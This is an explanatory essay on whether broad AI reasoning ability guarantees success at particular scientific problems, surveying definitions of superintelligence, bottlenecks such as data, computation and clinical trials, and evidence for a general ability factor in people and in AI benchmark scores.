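# Does broad reasoning ability guarantee success on particular scientific problems?

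## What is claimed when someone says a smart enough AI will solve a scientific problem?

In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that drug discovery and experimental biology have sped up far less than mathematics, and that many scientists in a survey said the bottleneck in their work had moved to later stages such as physical experiments.

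Abrishami, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledge using a language model. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic said that its AI had discovered an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR, after researchers set about 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the AI did this mostly on its own, but the company's experts do not know what the system does.

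Many people who see the proofs expect AI to solve problems in the rest of science too. In a video for investors in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the physicist Adam Frank (2026) rejects a similar leap from hard mathematics to "solving physics" and curing cancer. He holds that the proofs imply little for sciences that depend on experiment. The two sides are often arguing about different claims.

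### The systems in question

The systems behind the proofs are built on language models, which are programs that learn from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper well requires learning a good deal of chemistry, and the same training covers law, French and computer code. People speak of general ability because of this breadth.

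Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score (the "reward"), and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. For some tasks, a program can supply the score by comparing a final number with the known answer, running code against its tests, or passing a proof to a proof checker. The model can then practise on an enormous number of problems without a human marking the work. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, expects AI to take over tasks where the reward is clear and easy to obtain. It is much less obvious how to score "good science", or a drug that works well but has bad side effects and is very expensive.

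A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in extended steps, trying and revising approaches before answering. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, databases or laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the example of the company's own Co-Scientist, which generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses, then repeats the process. A specialised model is built for a narrow task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the structures of proteins.

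People compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Leading models now beat human experts on some very difficult ones, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. Larger models do not always perform better. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a genomics model with 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed one with 40 billion.

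General capability is the common level of performance inferred from a system's scores on many different tests. Task competence is reliable success at one specified task, under stated conditions and with stated tools and time. The dispute is about whether we can infer task competence from general capability.

### From a capable system to a solved problem

Spelled out, the inference looks like this, where X is any scientific problem:

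1. Some AI system will have very high general capability.
2. A system with that much general capability will be better than the best human scientists at the thinking that science requires.
3. Thinking that much better than human scientists' is enough to solve X.
4. Therefore the system will solve X.

Few people say outright that a smart enough AI will solve a particular scientific problem. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a related chain of views held by many people who work on AI. They expect that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. They think those systems may then squeeze a century of technological progress into a decade. Even this wouldn't guarantee a solution to any particular problem,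 since a century of progress can leave some problems unsolved, as the twentieth century did with the common cold.

General capability does not guarantee that an AI is better than scientists, because its abilities can be jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look no harder. An AI with a high average can still do poorly on the one task that X depends on.

People who say a smart enough AI will solve a scientific problem usually assume, without saying so, that better thinking is enough. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, calls this the "unspoken assumption that intelligence is all you need" and answers it with the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80% of the budget.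 These figures are a fair reply to anyone who thinks the physicists were sufficient, but they don't show that the physicists mattered little. Spending is a poor measure of what a step contributes, and Robert Oppenheimer told Congress that without scientists there would have been no bomb.

Amodei (2024) also qualifies the premise in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asking how much more progress each increment of intelligence brings and which other inputs run short once intelligence is plentiful. Mukunda uses this passage against the essay's own forecast that biology will advance as far in five to ten years with powerful AI as it otherwise would in 50 to 100.

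### Guarantee, prediction and better odds

Someone who says "AI will solve X" may mean that general capability is sufficient for success (a guarantee), that a capable enough system will very probably succeed (a reliable prediction), or only that success is more likely with the system than without it (a claim of raised probability). Here G stands for the presence of a highly capable system, and S for success at X within a stated time.

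| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | S in every possible case of G | A single possible case of G without S |
| Reliable prediction | P(S given G) is close to 1 | A record of frequent failure |
| Raised probability | P(S given G) is greater than P(S given no G) | Equal or better success without the system |

An AI could greatly improve the odds of solving a problem without making success likely. Suppose a capable AI would raise the chance of developing a powerful Alzheimer's drug within ten years from 5% to 25%. That would be a huge gain, worth a great deal of money, but the drug would still probably not be developed in that time.

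Evidence can therefore refute a guarantee of success without showing that AI fails to improve the odds. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, says that his company evaluated about 50 AI firms on the task of analysing 10,000 drug compounds, and that none independently produced a viable drug, as Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* That result rules out any guarantee about those firms' systems and counts against a reliable prediction of success. It provides almost no evidence about whether the systems raised the probability of success. We would need to compare it with the number of viable drugs that chemists without AI found among the same compounds, which may well be zero.

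A small experiment described by Google DeepMind, however, offers weak evidence that its AI system, Co-Scientist, can improve the odds of success. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates based on the literature and his decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and also promoted regeneration. But if exactly two of the five drugs work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 3 times in 10. The results in cells also may not hold in patients, and Google DeepMind chose this example to describe its own product.

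Public statements shift between stronger and weaker claims. Amodei's "will be" in the investor video is a prediction, with an "I think" attached to the date. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, describes the September forecast as being that AI "could help cure" most diseases within five to ten years. The letter to investors from Anthropic's founders, which Constantin quotes, predicts much faster progress in biology but only "potentially" the cures. Lauterbach's "impossible" is a reply to the video and does not rule out what the letter predicts. Mukunda concedes that intelligence might improve the hit rate in cancer research, but denies that it can get around the years that living systems take to respond to an experiment. Someone could accept both of Mukunda's points and still expect AI to do more for cancer patients than any other technology.

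### Four things a solution needs

How far the odds rise depends on what X demands. Solving a scientific problem takes:

1. the skill to reason about it;
2. enough information to single out the right answer;
3. a computation that available machines can finish;
4. the time and access to test candidate answers.

A solver who lacks any one of these cannot solve the problem. General capability affects skill directly and affects information, computation and testing indirectly. Most of the serious disagreement is about the indirect effects. Duraisamy sorts the obstacles a little differently, into deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. On that account, AI mainly relieves the shortage of intelligence and labour.

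Proving a conjecture, for example, takes rare skill but no new measurements of the world, because mathematicians have already written down the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. The axioms may leave a conjecture undecided, in which case there is no proof to find. Computation can also be an obstacle, because the number of possible chains of steps grows so quickly with their length that no machine can try them all.

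Testing a proof, though, takes little effort. Mathematicians can write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checkers had verified every step, according to Kai Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Frank attributes AI's success in mathematics to the subject's formal rules, but they explain how the proof was checked better than how it was found, because the rules were just as formal during the decades when neither people nor computers could find a proof.

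Finding a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease much more than the current antibody drugs, which have a modest effect, also takes skill. Somebody has to choose a target in the body and a molecule to act on it, but they have little data to go on. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data*, points out that the best method for studying a moving white blood cell is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables, once. That captures a single moment of a process that never stops changing, and brain cells that fail over many years inside living people are even harder to observe. The question may then be underdetermined, meaning that the available data fit several incompatible answers. Researchers can't solve this by simulating every molecule of an ageing brain, because no existing machine comes close to being able to do so. They have to use approximate models, and they need data to check whether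 the approximations are good.

Someone then has to test the drug, which takes enormous amounts of money and time. A trial can show that a drug slows a decline only if it runs long enough for untreated patients to decline. Any new drug has to get through laboratory experiments, animal tests, human trials and regulatory review, and Shrivastav puts the whole cycle at 10 to 12 years. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) puts the human trials at about seven years and more than a billion dollars per drug.

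On those figures, Amodei's "less than a decade" leaves under three years for all the work before trials. MIT Technology Review called the deadline impossible for this reason, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That claim is too strong for a single drug, since a good candidate that entered trials today could finish in time. But it is hard to see how the deadline could be met for all of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness unless trials get much faster.

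A scientist can have the right answer years before knowing that it is right. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind reports that Co-Scientist, given the same problem, returned five possible explanations within two days, with the team's own ranked first. Penadés recognized at once that it was correct because his laboratory had already done the work. Without those years of results, a scientist would have had five ranked hypotheses and a good idea of where to start.

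The four requirements also affect one another. Where testing is fast, as with proofs, the tests also serve as automatic rewards for reinforcement learning, which builds skill. Where testing is slow, the trials are themselves a source of knowledge. Teslo argues that they generate the human data on which better models would have to train, and that nothing else can replace it. Skill can also help with the other requirements. A better reasoner might get more out of each experiment, or design an instrument that can follow a living cell without killing it. Duraisamy emphasizes bottlenecks but allows that breakthroughs in intelligence could lead to tools that get past the physical ones in ways nobody can yet imagine.

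## Does any meaning of "superintelligence" guarantee success at a particular problem?

None of the standard definitions of "superintelligence" means "able to solve any problem", which would guarantee success by definition. Most of them compare a machine with people, and a machine can outperform people without solving X, the scientific problem at issue. Some definitions do make step 2 of the inference true (the system thinks better than the best human scientists), but step 3, that thinking so much better is enough to solve X, still needs an argument.

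### Better than any human

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

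Because the definition covers "all" intellectual activities, a machine with jagged abilities doesn't qualify if any person can keep up with it at even one. Step 2 is therefore true by definition, but step 3 is not. If the best human team has a 1% chance of curing a disease, a machine with ten times that chance will still probably fail.

The comparison also fails for easy tasks. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no intelligence could far surpass a bright ten-year-old at the game. Later authors usually write "virtually all" instead of "all". This avoids the absurdity but allows exceptions, and X may be one of them.

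An AI can do much better than people at a task and still fail on some problems within it. In June 2025 Microsoft presented an AI for diagnosis as a step on the path to "medical superintelligence". Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult published cases, in which the solver starts with a short description of the patient and then asks questions and orders tests. The AI reached the right diagnosis in up to 85.5% of them. Experienced doctors averaged 20%, although they had to work without colleagues or textbooks. Even at its best, the AI got about one case in seven wrong, and these were cases that someone had already solved. Diagnosis is also only one task within medicine, and diagnosing Alzheimer's perfectly would not provide a drug for it.

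Good's hopes for science were more modest than the definition might suggest. Good (1962) imagined letting the machines "tackle all the most difficult problems of science" and expected "giant strides" on the problems of medicine. This forecast of much faster progress could come true even if many of the problems remained unsolved.

### Faster, more numerous or smarter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name. In Fitch's *Letter from Utopia*, an interviewer quotes back to Bostrom the general definition, which covers any mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom then describes three forms that such a mind could take, and these have quite different implications for success at a particular problem.

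A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, points out that the outside world would seem very slow to it. Suppose a project takes two years of thinking and eight years of waiting for patients to respond. A mind that runs a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in less than a day, but the project still takes eight years. Speed makes success likely when a problem needs only a very long period of the kind of thinking people already do, which may be true of many mathematical conjectures. It does little for a problem that requires an idea beyond human reach, just as thinking a thousand times faster would not enable a dog to prove theorems.

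A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint "performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". It suits work that people can split into parts, but helps less with work they can't. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where a person ten times as fast finishes in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel finish only a bit sooner than one.

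The number of scientists grew enormously between 1800 and 2000, but the number of significant advances per year seems to have stayed about flat. A participant in the reading group counted advances on four lists and estimated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude over that period, roughly as much as the number of scientists grew. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a forum comment, and anyone who compiles a list of great discoveries may well pick a similar number for each decade regardless of how much scientists achieve.

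Another participant, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), blamed the subject matter. The first Nobel-winning experiments required a flake of graphene, a few wires and some low-temperature measurements. Within years, a publishable paper required stacking several perfectly clean layers without letting them touch in the wrong places. If that is the reason, science needed the extra scientists just to keep up its pace, and even a thousandfold increase in minds wouldn't guarantee that a particular hard problem gets solved.

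A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent, in the way that people are more intelligent than other animals. According to *Superintelligence 5*, it can carry out intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, and need not be better at the things they can do. This is the most promising of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence for a problem that everyone has failed to solve. But the definition doesn't specify which tasks become possible, so it doesn't establish whether X is one of them.

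Bostrom argues that the differences between these forms matter less in the long run, because any of them "could, over time, develop the technology necessary to create any of the others". On his view, they differ in what they can do directly but could eventually do the same things. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) finds this conclusion odd, and there is a good reason to hesitate to accept it. A fast mind of human quality can build a much smarter one only if human-quality thinking is enough to work out how. This is step 3 of the inference again, with "build a smarter machine" in place of X.

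### A score over every possible task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, dropped the comparison with people. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward, so a maze, a chess opponent and a chemistry laboratory would all count. Their formula gives every agent a single score:

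Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward has a fixed limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
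- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Both answers are consistent with the four numbers, but intelligence tests mark 58 wrong.

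For example, if there are only three environments, and their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

| | Task 1 (weight 0.5) | Task 2 (weight 0.25) | Task 3 (weight 0.125) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

Agent A's total is 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.0125, or about 0.69. Agent B's is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1125, or about 0.56. Agent A is more intelligent by this measure, but it does very badly at task 3, and agent B would be the better choice for that task.

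Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue can only play chess, so its universal intelligence is very low. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked in the past would score higher because it learns simple patterns in many environments, even though it would lose every chess game to Deep Blue.

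The weights are far more lopsided for a real scientific problem than in the table. An environment whose shortest program is 40 bits long, about the length of five typed letters, has a weight of less than one trillionth. Any description of an ageing human brain would be vastly longer, so an agent could go from complete success to complete failure on Alzheimer's disease without any visible change in its score.

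A defender of the measure would answer that high scorers are good learners and so can learn task 3. A theorem about the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, supports this answer. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, updates the probability of each as observations come in, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over time. Legg and Hutter report a proof that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this.

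This result comes closer to a guarantee than anything else in the literature on defining superintelligence, but it has large gaps. It sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and the best achievable performance may still be poor. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Legg and Hutter, adds that AIXI is optimal only on average across environments, so a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular benchmark.

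Some environments also penalize a learner before it has had a chance to learn how to avoid the penalty. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins each of the first twelve notes by saying yes, so any intelligent player says yes to the thirteenth, but the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. They conclude that intelligence means choosing the action most likely to succeed given what one knows, whether or not it succeeds. On that view, the most intelligent possible scientist could choose the drug target best supported by the evidence and still be wrong.

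Legg and Hutter concede that which of two agents ranks as more intelligent can also depend on the choice of reference computer, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. If the weights in the table were reversed, with 0.5 on task 3 and 0.125 on task 1, agent B would win by 0.68 to 0.39. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference computer is simple.

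*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights for a different reason, which is that they appeal to Occam's razor. It supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments. The objection is somewhat persuasive in biology, where evolution has produced many mechanisms that no one would have guessed by looking for the simplest explanation.

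### Google DeepMind's top level

Practical frameworks have gone back to comparing machines with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance and generality. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine about as capable as a person across most mental tasks.) A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system at least the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", requires outperforming all humans.

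A narrow system can reach that level too. Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold there for predicting protein structures, but they reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a general system that can do "a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match".

A general system earns a level by its performance on most tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably not 100%, and they reason that the remaining failures will at some point be "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". Ignoring those failures is sensible when deciding whether a machine is generally capable. But an open problem in Alzheimer's research is highly specialised and atypical, so a system could earn the level and still fail to solve it.

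A high percentile also means little on a task that nobody can do well. A machine whose best drug slowed Alzheimer's slightly more than today's drugs would outperform 100% of humans at treating the disease. The framework doesn't require physical skills, and it rates systems on what they could do, regardless of legal or social obstacles to using them. A system could therefore reach a high level even if it couldn't do the lab work or get the regulatory approval that a new drug needs.

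Genewein and colleagues use a much more demanding definition, under which an ASI "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives on virtually all tasks". For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform that group, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

This definition makes success likely for many problems. If such a group would have solved a problem in its ten years, an ASI will almost certainly solve it too, and only the words "virtually all" leave room for failure. If the group would have failed, the definition guarantees only a better attempt. Alzheimer's may well be a problem the group would have failed to solve. The real field was large, though far less well coordinated, and from 2010 to 2020 it had no drug that American or European regulators had approved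 for slowing the disease.

The tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own list of limits on any intelligence. One limit is real time, because an experiment on a living organism runs at the organism's pace when a simulation isn't precise enough to replace it. The others include the laws of physics, the cost of moving matter around, imperfect measurements, and questions that logic or computing power cannot settle.

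Genewein and colleagues conclude that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and that it is not certain to "cure" ageing. But their list of limits doesn't show that curing ageing is impossible, and they say that the list can't easily be used to make predictions about particular feats of that kind.

In its policy recommendations on superintelligence, OpenAI describes AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". Genewein and colleagues consider a similar standard, a system so capable that adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference. Both standards are very demanding, but if the smartest people with the best AI assistants can't solve X, a machine can meet either standard without solving it.

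### Is intelligence one scale?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to rank minds from less to more intelligent. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that not even humans have general intelligence. (Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.) They point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. We call him good because we compare him with other people. Similarly, they argue, humans think their own intelligence is general because they rarely notice the tasks that all humans are hopeless at.

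Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected this view in December 2025, accusing LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The claim is that the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, not that it performs well in every possible environment. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time, memory and attention are always finite, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

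The disagreement is smaller than it sounds when the question is whether AI will solve a particular problem. Hassabis defends the generality of brains "given enough time, memory and data", and a shortage of time or data might stop a brilliant reasoner from curing a disease. One can therefore accept everything he says about brains and still deny that superintelligence guarantees success at a particular problem.

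Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists. A system with a fixed amount of energy does better at a few tasks if it doesn't spread that energy over many, and training on one task can damage performance on another. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no single method works best on every problem. They think it highly unlikely that an AI built to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would predict the structures as well as a specialist like AlphaFold.

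The evidence since then is more mixed. The systems behind the major proofs of 2026 were developed from language models that had also learned law and French. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system could match the specialists if it developed specialised parts. That concession weakens their argument considerably, because a general AI with an excellent protein-folding part would be good enough for most people who work on protein folding.

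In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system learns something new. Curing Alzheimer's is a useful task that humans can't do, so whether this definition guarantees a cure depends on what "adapt" means. If it means getting better at the task, the system may improve for years and never find a cure. If it means succeeding at the task, such a system will cure Alzheimer's by definition, but then we have no reason to believe that anyone can build one. In the same way, any definition strong enough to guarantee success moves all the doubt about step 3 into step 1, the claim that such a system will exist.

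Philosophers have also criticized the single scale because AI's abilities are uneven. Eric Schwitzgebel describes AI as a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others and makes mistakes that few people would make. Susan Schneider compares such systems to savants, people with an extraordinary gift in one area and serious difficulties elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues, who do use a single scale, accept that real systems' abilities may be uneven compared with people's.

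If AI is strange in this way, a silly mistake is poor evidence that a system lacks great general ability, and a brilliant proof is poor evidence that it can design a good experiment. With people, we often infer one ability from another. We expect the student who wins the mathematics prize to do well in physics too, and we are usually right, because human abilities tend to be correlated.

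## Does ability in one field predict ability in another?

Ability in one field loosely predicts ability in another, both in people and in AI models. Someone who is excellent at most things can still do badly at a particular one.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together perfectly, 0 means a high score on one test gives no reason to expect a high score on the other, and a negative correlation means people who score high on one tend to score low on the other. Spearman explained the positive correlations by a single quantity, general intelligence, which he called g.

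A general factor, or g, is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Krakauer (2026) reviews the evidence for g in people in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores, and the rest comes from narrower abilities and luck on the day. Two independently designed sets of tests produce general factors that correlate above 0.95, and g predicts school results, job performance and health.

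The factor summarises the scores but doesn't explain why they rise together. Spearman suggested that the cause was a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small, separate abilities, and that any two tests share some of them. Algebra and law exams both take careful reading and a good memory, so their scores would correlate even if mental energy didn't exist. Researchers now disagree about AI in much the same way.

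The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides some of the best evidence on whether early test scores predict scientific work. It began in 1971 and follows more than 5,000 talented people in five groups. Researchers selected four of the groups by giving the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to children of about 12 or 13. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that an exam written for older students is hard enough to tell very able children apart.

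*Ability Differences among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 of these children, all in the top 1% of ability, for more than 25 years. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher mathematics scores by age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue that there is no threshold above which extra ability stops mattering. In their view, a threshold seems to exist only when researchers use small samples, short follow-ups, tests that are too easy or achievements that are too common.

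The balance of abilities also matters. Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, tracked 2,409 participants and found that their level (mathematics plus verbal score) predicted how likely they were to produce creative work at all, while their tilt (mathematics minus verbal score) predicted whether they produced it in the sciences or the arts. A child with 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal has the same level as a child with the reverse scores, but the first has a tilt of +200 and the second −200.

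Even extreme scores left much about later achievement uncertain. The study's ablest group scored in the top 0.01% for their age, and Vanderbilt University (2014) lists their achievements by age 38. About 44% had a doctorate in research, medicine or law, compared with a few percent of American adults. The roughly 320 people in the group had published 392 peer-reviewed papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, or a little over one each. Many had gone into business, law or health care, so the average is a poor guide to how much those who chose research published. But publishing a paper or getting a patent is also much easier than solving a problem that a whole field has failed to solve.

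In the 1920s Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, began a study of gifted children that eventually included 1,528 people, most of whom had qualified through very high IQ scores. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two children he screened and rejected later did: William Shockley, for work on the transistor, and Luis Alvarez, for work in particle physics.

Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold...*, attribute the two rejections to the rarity of the prize and the very high cut-off. Critics often treat the rejections as proof that IQ tests can't identify great scientists, but when winners are so rare, even a test that greatly improves the odds of finding one can miss them all. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that one child in 100,000 grows up to win a science Nobel, and that children who pass Terman's test are 50 times as likely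 to. His 1,528 children would then win 0.76 prizes on average, with a 47% chance of winning none.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines people who apply for a PhD outside their original discipline. Universities were less likely to admit them, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to write exceptional papers. Low general ability is unlikely to explain these results, since the students had been admitted despite the disadvantage. They may have lacked training in the new field or been less sure that they wanted to be in it. Admissions committees seem to have similar concerns, because a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions.

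### The general factor in AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. One common method is principal component analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted total of the columns that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. The second is another weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. The first component would capture all the differences if a single ability determined every score, while no component would stand out if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities.

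*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the first component captures about half of the variation in benchmark scores. Every benchmark listed has a positive weight on this component, and the weights are fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model that does well on science questions therefore tends to do well on programming and mathematics too.

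A second, much smaller component separates agentic tasks from vision and mathematics. Benchmarks in which a model does office work or operates a computer have positive weights on it, while two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath have negative weights. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, hence its name, "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks Anthropic seems to have given Claude this profile on purpose. The component is only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the table with estimates based on similar models, which may make the data look tidier than they are.

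Epoch AI has also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, were correlated almost as strongly as pairs from the same category (medians of 0.68 and 0.79).

Epoch AI warns that these correlations arise partly from comparing models released in different years. One set of scores includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer of those two would score higher on almost any test. Similarly, if we gave running and arithmetic tests to children aged 5 to 15, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both, but the correlation might almost disappear among children of the same age.

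Krakauer tries to remove the effect of progress over time. Across 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component captures 90% of the variation. He then fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeps only how far each model lies above or below the line. The first component still captures 77% of the variation in what remains. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others, so progress over time explains only part of the general factor.

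The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer divides the models by release date and repeats the analysis on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Models released | Number of models | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
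| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The drop came as developers began to release reasoning models, and Krakauer sees it as a sign of growing specialisation. This is plausible, but the last row contains only four models, which he acknowledges are too few to confirm a second factor. When he adds models one by one to a single growing sample, the first component always captures at least 90%.

After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer finds that scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate (0.59), as do scores in school arithmetic and short programs (0.53). Models that do relatively well on one pair tend to do relatively badly on the other. This negative relationship is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because subtracting a factor that weights five tests about equally leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model. That forces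 the average correlation between the remainders to be about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

Other data sets also show a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare 4,272 models on 56 subjects from law to physics. The median correlation between subjects is 0.916, but about 98% of those models are versions that users modified from a fairly small number of originals.

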